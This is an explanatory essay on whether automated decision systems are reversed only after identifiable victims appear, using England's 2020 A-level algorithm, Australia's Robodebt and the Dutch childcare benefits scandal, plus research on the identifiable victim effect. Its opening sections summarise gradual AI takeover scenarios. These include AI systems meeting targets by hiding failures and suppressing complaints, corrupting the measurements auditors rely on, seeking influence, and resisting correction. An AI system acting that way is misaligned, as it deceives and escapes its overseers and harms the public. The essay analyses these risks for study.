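# Do automated systems get withdrawn only when they harm identifiable people?

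## The argument and what it claims

Governments and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, things like who receives a welfare payment and what grade a student gets. Some of these systems do harm, and the people in charge sometimes withdraw them. A reversal is a decision to withdraw, suspend or replace an automated system already in use. An early cancellation ends a plan or a pilot, and is usually cheaper. The best-known reversals followed harm to British students, Australian welfare recipients and Dutch parents.

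Such episodes bear on a larger dispute about whether people will keep control of a society that hands more and more of its work to artificial intelligence. Some observers find them reassuring because people noticed when automation went wrong, and its use stopped. The argument examined here, made in reply, is that particular people in those cases knew they had been harmed and could point to the source, whereas slow damage to public knowledge or institutions might produce no such people. The old cases would then be a poor guide to that kind of damage.

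### Losing control by small steps

Gradual loss of control is a scenario in which people lose influence over society to AI systems through many small steps rather than a single takeover. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and much-discussed version in *What failure looks like* (2019), contrasting it with the stock image of a malicious machine that seizes power by surprise. He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly. Reported crimes, for instance, are easier to count than prevented ones. Institutions therefore give their AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and under heavy optimisation the proxy diverges from the real goal. An automated police force told to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer might begin by doing better police work, but eventually it would meet its targets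 by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first spot the problems, choose better proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. Eventually human reasoning can no longer keep up with the system, and automated processes take over the repairs, optimizing for measurable targets of their own. Populist movements push for reform without knowing what to change. States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is divided because people really are getting richer. There may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

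The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence and may fail abruptly. Christiano thinks society may not respond to this risk until it gets "a clear warning shot", because precautions cost money and nobody knows how large the risk is. But people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

"Gradual" here means that the change happens in many steps, which need not take decades. In replies to readers of the post, Christiano wrote that the period in which people could still have changed course might look quite brief to an onlooker. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

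Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states stay roughly in line with what people want partly because people control them explicitly, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems have needed human workers and human minds to function. A state that needs its citizens, for example, has a reason to look after them. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both explicit control and this dependence on people. The effects may also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

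### What the critics answer

The obvious objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes it in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička grants that the gradual scenarios contain feedback loops but objects that every loop makes matters worse. Yet disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance: English textile workers rose against power looms in 1811–1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with limits on AI among their demands. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would fail to reflect on changes of this size, and adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

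This is a fair complaint about some of the literature, but it applies less to Christiano, whose scenario includes both repairs and revolts, all of which eventually fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider conflict, as Jedlička acknowledges, but only in passing, and they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it. The dispute is therefore about whether the reaction would be directed at the right target in time.

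Jedlička's examples also have something in common. The weavers and the screenwriters each had a livelihood to lose and a machine or an employer to blame. They are good evidence that people resist when they can see what is hurting them. They are much weaker evidence about a harm that costs nobody a job. (Jedlička concedes, too, that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.)

Carl Shulman gave a different reason for optimism in a comment on Christiano's post. He considers the half-lost world unstable. If people have AI that is fairly well aligned, meaning that it does roughly what they intend, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control. In this forecast, people correct the harm because they have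 gained the means to do so, not because of outrage or victims.

### The reply in four premises

The reply to the critics has no canonical statement, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Past reversals came where the harm was concentrated, where people could attribute it to a system, and where it fell on identifiable people.
2. Those features helped to cause the reversals.
3. Gradual AI harm to public knowledge or to institutions would lack those features.
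4. Nothing else would do their work.

Therefore past reversals are poor evidence about whether people would correct gradual harm.

The conclusion is only about what one can infer from the record. Someone could accept it and still expect societies to correct gradual harm, perhaps on Shulman's grounds, but they could not cite the British students as proof.

The second premise does not follow from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 harmful systems are in use and 90 of them have identifiable victims. If the authorities withdraw half of each group, they withdraw 45 systems with victims and 5 without. Nine in ten withdrawals then involve identifiable victims, even though having victims did not make a system more likely to be withdrawn. A collection of famous reversals can therefore establish the pattern but not its cause. Identifying the cause also requires evidence about systems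 that had victims and stayed in use, systems that had none, and why people made each decision.

The fourth premise looks the most open to challenge, because it rules out every substitute, including audits, official statistics, whistleblowers, competitors and better AI. Christiano's scenario offers a defence, which is that if the optimisation corrupts the measurements, auditors and statisticians will be reading numbers that look fine. But this happens late in the scenario. Early on, by Christiano's own account, people notice problems and patch them. So the premise might be false now and become true later, in which case the useful question is how much people correct before the measurements are corrupted.

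### The terms, in one example

Suppose a benefits office installs a faulty software tool to check claims and stop payments to people who do not qualify.

Suppose first that the tool wrongly cuts off 400 parents. This is a concentrated harm: it falls heavily on few people, so each has much to gain from ending it. Each parent is an identifiable victim, a particular person whom the sufferer, an observer or a court can pick out as harmed. A parent who sees the loss as a wrong and blames someone for it also has a grievance, but one who assumes that they filled in the form badly does not. Attribution goes further, and means tracing the harm to a particular system and to those responsible for it. If the office's letters give no reason, all 400 parents may blame a clerk or the government of the day. The harm would then be concentrated but not attributed to the tool, which will go on running.

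*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes a similar case. Bill Baine, an American, claimed unemployment benefits after the authorities had begun to check identities with a facial-recognition service called ID.me. The software failed to recognise Baine's face. The alternative was a video appointment, but the screen showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes, which did not change for weeks. Baine rang various offices, and a daughter drove in from out of town to help for a day. Baine went months without benefits. A journalist finally guessed that a patchy internet connection was the cause and suggested a library computer in another town, where approval still took hours. Baine knew that something was wrong and which service was blocking the claim, but could find nobody to explain the failure or take responsibility for it.

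In the same case, the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Officials presumed that some of those who stopped receiving benefits were fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were people like Baine.

If the fault instead made the tool underpay two million people by £2 a month, the harm would be diffuse, meaning spread so thinly that no one has much to gain from acting alone. Harm to a shared good, such as trust in public services, is also diffuse. Each person would lose £24 a year, which is hardly worth an appeal, although the total would be £48 million. Yet the harm can be entirely legible, meaning that the people and institutions able to act can see, describe and record it. An auditor would only need to compare the payments with the rules and publish the difference. The auditor could also list every person affected and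 name the tool, but no one would have a strong reason to complain.

A third version of the fault produces statistical victims, people who are harmed but whom nobody can identify. If a sound assessment would refuse 1,000 of 10,000 borderline applicants and the tool refuses 1,200, about 200 people have lost their benefits because of the fault, but none of the 1,200 can tell whether they are among them. Thomas and Bartolo compare this to a chemical plant whose neighbours develop asthma. The plant may well be to blame for some of the cases, but a given patient may not be able to link the illness to its emissions.

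Two more terms concern the institutions that respond. Standing is the legal right to bring a case, and it often requires a personal injury. The 400 parents would probably have it, but a citizen who only thinks that the benefits system has become less trustworthy probably would not. The law scholar Nathalie Smuha, whose work Thomas and Bartolo summarise, argues that Western legislation on algorithms relies heavily on individual rights, while European environmental law has mechanisms for showing harm to society as a whole. A news hook is a dated event that gives journalists and politicians a reason to take up a problem now. The arrival of 400 letters on one morning is a news hook, but a slow fall in the quality of decisions doesn't provide one unless somebody publishes a report on it.

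Blame can have effects even when it is wrong. Jedlička observes that when companies lay people off, whom the public holds responsible matters more than whether AI caused the job losses. People could in principle turn against an AI system over a harm that nobody has properly traced to its cause, and could just as well turn against the wrong system.

### A strong reading and a weak one

Nothing so far establishes how much the victims contributed to the reversals. The strong reading of the argument is that no reversal happens without identifiable victims, and the weak reading is that such victims make a reversal more likely or faster.

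The strong reading is easy to test, because one clear counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would have to be a system that was withdrawn while in use, at a time when nobody could name a person it had harmed. The reasons for the decision would also have to be on record, since an official who cites an audit may have been worrying about a lawsuit. A system cancelled before anyone depended on it would not count, because that is a different sort of decision and victims would have had little time to appear.

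A single counterexample does not refute the weak reading, just as one lifelong smoker who reaches 95 does not refute the link between smoking and early death. Refuting it would take a comparison of harms of similar size, some with identifiable victims and some without, that found no difference in how often or how soon the authorities act. Detailed histories could also count against it if they repeatedly showed that the authorities were already moving towards withdrawal when the victims came forward.

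The weak reading, that identifiable victims make a reversal more likely, is much more plausible than the strong one, but it supports weaker conclusions. Past cases are a decent guide to harms without identifiable victims if such victims raise the chance of a reversal from 40% to 50%, but they are nearly useless if the increase is from 2% to 50%. The weak reading is consistent with both, so a defender of the argument needs some idea of the size of the effect as well as its direction.

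"Faster" also matters because gradual loss of control may become irreversible before a slow correction arrives. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) lists five ways in which Christiano's first scenario could become locked in: short-term incentives and failures of collective action, regulatory capture, honest uncertainty about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI together with the loss of human skills, and resistance by the AI systems. Not all of these would prevent correction. A benefits office that cannot do without its tool can still repair it, provided that someone there understands what is wrong with it. But if even one or two of them operate, and the period for changing course is as short as Christiano suggested it might be, a correction delayed ten years because no identifiable person was harmed may come too late.

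## Three reversals: students, welfare recipients and parents

The three best-known reversals took very different lengths of time. In England, the government abandoned an exam-grading algorithm four days after students received their results. Australia's government used an unlawful method to claim debts from welfare recipients for more than four years, and Dutch parents fought their tax office for even longer. Each case had identifiable victims almost from the start, so this section examines what those victims did and what depended on other people.

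### England's A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at about 18. Universities make offers that depend on particular grades, so a student who needs AAA and gets AAB can lose the place. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams. He directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades without them and keep the results close to those of earlier years.

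For each subject, schools gave Ofqual the grade that teachers expected each student to achieve and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Accepting the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the top grade, from 7.8% to 13.9%, so for most students Ofqual used the ranking and ignored the teacher's grade.

Steven Proud of the University of Bristol explains the method in an article for the Economics Observatory. Ofqual took the grades that a school's students had achieved in the subject, usually over the previous three years. It adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils sit at 16, compared with earlier groups. This gave a fixed distribution of grades for the class. Each student's place in it depended on a percentile:

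percentile = (rank − 0.5) ÷ number of students in the class

Proud's example is a class of 20 in which the top 1% can get an A*, the top 25% at least an A, the top 45% at least a B and the top 65% at least a C. The student in tenth place has a percentile of 9.5 ÷ 20, or 47.5%, and gets a C. The student in ninth place has 42.5% and gets a B, even if their teachers saw almost no difference between the two. The best student has 2.5% and cannot get an A*, however good their work, because the class would need at least 50 students for anyone to qualify. Two students fail because some students in earlier years failed, whatever their teachers think of them.

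The method did not work for very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for classes with fewer than five students and blended them with the method's results for classes of between five and 15. Private schools tend to be smaller, so their students were more likely to keep their teachers' generous grades. In a statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) said it had known about this problem and could not solve it, but that its method still reduced private schools' advantage overall.

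On 13 August, students learned their results. Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of grades from the teachers' assessments and raised 2.2%.

The harm was unusually easy to see. Everyone got their results on the same day. Disappointed students could compare the official grade with their teachers' grade, and many could name the university place they had lost because of the difference. Obvious examples included the roughly 1,400 results that were three or more grades below the teachers' assessment.

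The comparison could not show that a particular grade was wrong, because nobody had sat the exam. Huy Duong, a parent who had warned about the algorithm beforehand, later looked at Ofqual's own tests and reports in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that a grade had a 25% to 50% chance of being incorrect, depending on the subject. Even the lower figure would mean about 180,000 wrong A-level grades. But this estimate doesn't identify which grades were wrong, so the misgraded students were, strictly speaking, statistical victims. The teachers' grades made a somewhat different group identifiable, which included some students whose teachers had graded them too generously.

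The exception was students whose teachers had, perhaps without realising it, fitted their grades to the school's past results before submitting them. These students could lose out by much the same logic as everyone else, but their official grades matched their teachers' grades, so they had no gap to complain about. Duong noted that they might have no way to appeal. They gained nothing from the reversal, though there were no better grades on file for them.

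The other students acted at once. They demonstrated in London, signed petitions and began preparing legal challenges. Scotland, where results came out earlier, had dropped a similar model on 11 August, and Wales and Northern Ireland also changed course before England did. According to PoliticsHome's *Downgraded A-Level and GCSE results ditched as Gavin Williamson U-turns*, senior Conservatives, including the chair of the Commons education committee and a former education secretary, were pressing their own government. On 17 August, Williamson, who had said there would be no U-turn, gave every student the higher of the two grades. The decision also covered GCSEs, whose results were not yet out. Younger pupils owed this early cancellation largely to the A-level students.

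Politicians disagreed about the cause of the reversal. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called it a victory for young people who had made their voices heard. Williamson said that evidence from Ofqual and others had become clearer over the weekend. Each explanation suited the politician who gave it, so the statement to MPs by Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, is more useful. When Ofqual consulted on its aims, 89% of respondents agreed with them. But Taylor wrote that the belief that a policy is fair overall "changes very quickly when the impact is felt at an individual level".

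This is about as direct as evidence for the importance of identifiable victims gets, but the respondents had approved the aims without knowing how often the algorithm would be wrong. Duong points out that Ofqual published its accuracy figures only on results day, so some respondents may have changed their minds because of what they learned about its accuracy. Taylor also argued that no better algorithm would have been much more acceptable. Ofqual had built this one and so had an interest in that view, but it is supported by the fact that all four nations of the United Kingdom tried some version of the approach and gave it up.

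The reversal was also easy to carry out, because the teachers' grades already existed. Some of the burden fell on the next year's applicants, who had fewer places open to them because some universities had filled their popular courses and offered students incentives to wait until 2021. None of those later applicants could know whether they had missed a place for this reason.

### Australia's Robodebt

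Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculates entitlements for each fortnight using the earnings recipients report for it. The tax office holds only the totals that employers report, often for a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly across the fortnights of the employment and treated the result as the person's real income in each fortnight.

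Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or 13 fortnights, then studies for the other half, remaining formally employed but earning nothing. While studying, they receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar they earned above $150 in that fortnight. These figures are invented and the benefit rule is simplified.

- Their true income while studying is zero, so they are entitled to the full $500.
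- The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages out at $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights.
- Someone earning $1,000 would lose half of $850, or $425, and receive only $75.
- Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525.

The student has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, notes on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year does not match the tax year.

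Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's since 2001, but when a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, staff used to ask the employer or bank for the actual fortnightly figures. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) describes how Robodebt left out that check and required people to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. The number of potential debts Centrelink could raise went from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Centrelink often added a 10% penalty for failing to respond, and it could take the money out of a person's tax refund.

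The victims were easy to find. Calls to Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, rose by 300%. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Legal centres, academics and people with debts kept pressing the government from 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Senate held inquiries. The government made small changes but continued to average people's income.

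Some recipients won their cases. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement, Murphy (2021) counted about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging by the end of May 2017. The government neither followed them nor appealed. The law professor Terry Carney, in an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), puts the eventual number at 220 and says the tribunal dealt with only five in every 10,000 of the false debts. He regards the failure to appeal as deliberate. An appeal would have made the rulings public, whereas the tribunal heard these cases in private at its first level, so hardly anyone except the winners learned why their debts had been cancelled.

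A former media adviser told the royal commission that the minister, Alan Tudge, had asked for the files of people who appeared in critical stories (The New Daily, *'Shut this story down'*, 2023). Tudge's office passed selected details to journalists to "correct the record". The commission judged that this discouraged criticism, damaged the credibility of complaints and was an abuse of power. Many people in the class action told the court they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats.

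The scheme continued even after people died. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, quotes the commission's finding that suicides may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but not to any substantive review of the scheme. The Ombudsman was responsible for examining the scheme as a whole. According to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a summary by the independent MP Kate Chaney, an anti-corruption inquiry found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

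The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017. By then, people knew that they had been harmed, they had a system to blame, and there was plenty of news coverage. This seems to be everything the argument about victims requires, yet the scheme ran for nearly three more years.

### Masterton and Amato

A lawsuit finally worked, at the second attempt. The first was for Madeleine Masterton, who had worked part time while studying. In 2018 Centrelink demanded $3,725.04 from her, plus a penalty. In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid asked the Federal Court to declare the demand unlawful. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87. It then recalculated using the income she had originally declared and found no debt. The government's lawyers argued that without a debt the court had nothing left to decide.

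The manoeuvre shows a weakness in relying on individual victims, because a government can settle with the person who complains and go on treating everyone else as before. This costs little if few people complain. The court never had to rule on whether the manoeuvre would have worked, because Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case in June 2019.

The new client, Deanna Amato, did not learn of the debt for almost a year, because Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address. Amato found out when the government took a tax refund of more than $1,700. (Victoria Legal Aid's *Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues* (2019) put the original debt at $2,754, but its later account put it at $3,215.38.) Amato had worked full time for part of the year and casually after starting a course, so averaging had overstated the relevant income almost fourfold. Once the case began,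 Centrelink obtained the payslips and found an overpayment of $1.48. It waived this amount and returned the refund. Its own calculations, which Amato's lawyers got through a freedom of information request, showed that it had underpaid Amato by about $480.

So Amato's debt was gone too. But the government had held Amato's money for months, and according to Carney, the case continued only because the government would not pay interest on that money. Masterton's lawyers had no such claim. The government eventually agreed to pay Amato $92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

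On 19 November 2019, before the hearing, an internal email told Centrelink staff to stop raising debts on averages alone. The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action the same day. On 27 November, with both sides' agreement, the court declared the demand on Amato invalid. *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* (Carney, 2019) cites press reports that the government had relied on its in-house lawyers for over three years and had only recently asked for outside advice, which exposed the problem. The minister responsible described the change as a refinement affecting a small cohort.

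The immediate cause was therefore probably a legal opinion, which the government sought when a judge was about to examine the scheme. The court case needed a plaintiff, and in that sense Amato was indispensable, but hundreds of thousands of others could have brought the same complaint. Unlike most of them, Amato had free lawyers who wanted a ruling on the method and continued the case after the debt was gone.

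### How many victims Robodebt had

Published totals range from under 400,000 to almost 650,000, mainly because they count different people.

| Number of people | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 381,000 | Those from whom the government recovered money on unlawful debts | Murphy |
| About 394,000 | Those whom the class action enabled to recover compensation, as of 2021 | Murphy |
| About 433,000 | Those against whom the government asserted unlawful debts | Murphy |
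| About 526,000 | Those who received the 794,000 debts that Carney calls false and unlawful | University of Sydney |
| About 648,000 | All members of the class action, including some 202,000 who received no money in the 2021 settlement | Murphy |

The best figure for most purposes is 433,000, which counts people whose debts depended on averaging, whether or not they paid. The largest total also includes people whom Robodebt contacted but whose final debts were generally based on payslips or bank statements. The unlawful debts came to at least $1.763 billion, or about $4,000 per person, so the harm was concentrated even though it fell on a great many people.

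In 2020, the government cancelled the debts and promised to refund about $751 million. The 2021 settlement added $112 million. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026 with up to $475 million in compensation. It includes some bereaved relatives for the first time. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects most of them to receive fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments to start only in mid-2028.

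### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a benefit towards childcare costs in advance and settles the account later, so reclaiming money is a normal part of the scheme. Accounts of the scandal often treat two separate failures as one.

One was the recovery rules, under which the tax office held for years that parents who could not account for their full share of the costs had no right to any of the benefit. If childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000 and the parent paid €800 of the remaining €1,000, the tax office could reclaim the whole €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim a small sum. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. A clerk could have applied it without an algorithm and ruined the same family.

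The other was risk scoring. From 2013, the tax office used a self-learning model to estimate which benefit applications were likely to contain errors, and staff examined those with the highest scores. This model was separate from SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including as an indicator in the model. The model could therefore help determine who came under suspicion, and the recovery rules set how much those people might have to repay.

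Not every victim came to the tax office's attention through the model. In 2014, its fraud investigators targeted a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used it. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, began taking on the parents' cases that year. Each parent saw only one incomprehensible decision, but González Pérez had many similar files and could see that the tax office was doing the same thing to a whole group, many of whom had a migrant background.

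The national ombudsman largely took the parents' side in 2017 and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, reached a similar conclusion in a memo the same year. Managers did not act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. Omtzigt belonged to one of the governing parties, which made the questions harder to dismiss as opposition tactics. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published documents and parents' stories. When parents obtained their files, they found many pages blacked out.

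The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee found that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, nearly seven years after González Pérez took the first cases. Elections were due in March anyway, and the prime minister's party won them. By then the tax office had stopped using the risk model, and the court had abandoned its harsh reading of the law. Those changes matter more here than the resignation, but only the first is a reversal of an automated system.

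The usual estimate at the time was that about 26,000 parents had been victims. The government then promised €30,000 to each wronged parent after a fairly light check. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the authorities had accepted roughly 40,000. People still disagreed in 2026 about who had been a victim, partly because the term is hard to define. A parent who lost a year's benefit over a genuine mistake suffered under the recovery rules, even if nobody falsely accused them of fraud. Others may have faced only an ordinary correction. Newspapers can report on identifiable victims long before anyone agrees on a full list.

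### Why only the students won within days

The scale of the harm does not explain why some systems were withdrawn faster than others. Losing a university place is serious, but Robodebt made unlawful demands on more than 400,000 people and contributed to some people's deaths. If identifiable victims were enough to get a system withdrawn, the Australian government would have stopped Robodebt in early 2017.

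One difference is that the Australian and Dutch decisions were accusations, while nobody had accused the students of anything. The students' teachers had vouched for them in writing, and they had parents in every constituency, including those of the Conservative MPs who turned on Williamson. Anyone who complained about a Robodebt was recorded by the government as owing it money, and had perhaps cheated, which gave other people a reason not to believe the complaint. Tudge exploited this in his use of the files, and it would have been much harder to do the same to an 18-year-old with a disappointing grade.

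Time pressure also helped the students. Universities were filling their places, so a correction in the autumn would have come too late for many applicants. Robodebt letters reached people one household at a time over several years, and the government never faced a similar deadline. Cost mattered too, because Williamson could switch to grades that schools had already submitted. The Australian government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and admitting the error meant paying refunds as well as losing savings.

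The students had public sympathy, a deadline and an easy alternative, so their case cannot show which advantage mattered most.

In both of the slow cases, government lawyers had already seen the problem. Lawyers in Australia's Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before Robodebt had sent any letters, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Palmen's memo came more than three years before the Dutch government fell. Both institutions had the information they needed, and the victims and their allies mattered mainly because they made it harder to keep ignoring. This supports the premise that little besides victims gets a system withdrawn, but only up to a point, because both cases became scandals. When a department listens to its lawyers and drops a scheme, there is usually no scandal, so the case is left out of lists like this one.

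## Identifiable victims and public sympathy

One explanation for why victims matter is that other people feel sorry for them. A minister might be able to ignore a table of unlawful debts but not a student crying on the evening news, because voters care more about a person they have seen than about a number.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example of public sympathy for identifiable victims in an essay on the value of saving lives, published in *Problems in Public Expenditure Analysis* (1968). If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, he wrote, small donations will swamp the post office. But if people read that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

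Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to identifiable victims than to statistical ones. They often cite "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 from the public. But Schelling's two cases differ in several ways. The girl is young, readers can picture her, and she will certainly die without the money, whereas each hospital patient faces only a slightly higher risk. Any of these differences might explain the donations, so researchers had to separate their effects.

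### The original experiments

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) varied only whether the victim had already been chosen when a donor decided how much to give. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who had kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it. Some donors drew their recipient's number before deciding how much to give, while others drew it afterwards, and no donor ever learned whose number it was. Donors who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others.

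The same researchers then paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey and invited them to give some of the money to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that helps poor families build homes. Everyone read about the same four families. Half also read that the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and the other half that it would choose later. Neither group learned which family would get it. Average donations were $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

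These results are slightly odd if sympathy is the explanation, since the donors had nobody in particular to feel sorry for. Small and Loewenstein asked 42 other students how sympathetic they felt towards the family, and the wording of the letter made no detectable difference. (Those students were not giving away any money, which may have dulled their reactions.)

In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested something much closer to Schelling's contrast. They asked 121 people, each of whom had just earned $5, to donate to a Save the Children hunger appeal. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read a short description of her poverty. Others read figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. When the researchers explained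 the identifiable victim effect before asking for donations, the average for Rokia fell to $1.36, but donations to the statistical victims hardly changed.

Figures alone could have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia, but $1.43 when they read about her together with the famine statistics. Arguments over a public system usually involve totals, such as how many people it affects and how much it saves. If totals reduce sympathy, people will often feel less of it in a political debate than when reading a charity's letter.

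Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether the effect extends to groups. They told 247 Israeli students about either one sick child or eight, whose treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total in both cases. They also varied how much the students learned about the children. The students said they would give these average amounts, in shekels:

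| What the students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the children were ill | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Full identification nearly doubled the offers to a single child but did not raise offers to the group. Each average comes from only about 30 students, so the averages are noisy, and even the apparent drop from 47 to 26 shekels was not statistically significant. In a later experiment with real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children.

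If identification helps only single victims, sympathy does not easily explain the British, Australian and Dutch reversals, which all involved thousands of people. The public would have had to react to individuals singled out, presumably by the press. Kogut and Ritov also warned that their victims were attractive children from the students' own society, and that other victims might not get the same response. An adult whom the government accuses of cheating on benefits is very different from a sick two-year-old.

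### What happened to the finding

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. Identification was therefore associated with only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping (r squared). The effect was reliable mainly in favourable conditions, such as when researchers showed people a photograph of a single poor child who bore little blame for the problem.

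Even this average may be too high, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the experiments with a method that tries to correct for this bias, and estimated r = 0.002, with a Bayes factor of 14.93 against the effect.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Here, the results were about 15 times as likely if identification makes no difference as if it makes some. The probability that there is no effect also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A person who started at even odds should now be about 94% sure that there is no effect, while a person who thought the effect was ten times as likely to exist as not should be about 60% sure.

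The calculation also depends on how large the statisticians expected any effect to be, and critics object to this. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about this method of meta-analysis, argues that it can pull real effects towards zero twice. The method fits many statistical models and averages their answers. Models that allow for an effect assume at the start that small effects are more likely than large ones, so they might estimate a true effect of 0.20 as 0.10. The method then averages in models that fix the effect at zero. If those get half the weight, the final estimate is 0.05.

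The post includes a simulation of 100 sets of studies in which the true average effect was 0.20 but only positive results were published. The method's average estimate was 0.065. In 31 of the 100 cases, it produced a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect, which researchers conventionally call moderate evidence.

This criticism is a good reason not to take the figure of 0.002 literally, but it isn't specific to donations. Lee and Feeley's average was tiny before anyone corrected it, and large new experiments avoid the problem because nobody has to guess at missing studies.

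Most of those experiments have failed to find the effect. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with Rokia and found no sign of the effect. FORRT's database of replications lists this result as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 1,835 Americans; the original had 112 students. Identifying the victims made no difference to donations, whether there was one child or eight. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with almost 8,000 people in total. Pictures and stories about a child changed people's feelings but did not raise their donations. In one study, people offered less after reading a personal letter from parents to a child with cancer than after reading about a hospital's work.

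All these replications used hypothetical donations, and people may be generous to everyone when it costs them nothing. The repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment also limited offers to $5, and many participants chose the maximum, which could have hidden a difference. But Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments also used hypothetical money and still found the effect. Lesner and Rasmussen tested the effect with real donations in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (2014). They wrote to 25,797 people who had given to a charity before, and a letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than a letter about statistical victims. Past donors may need less persuading than strangers, but they are also the people charities ask most often.

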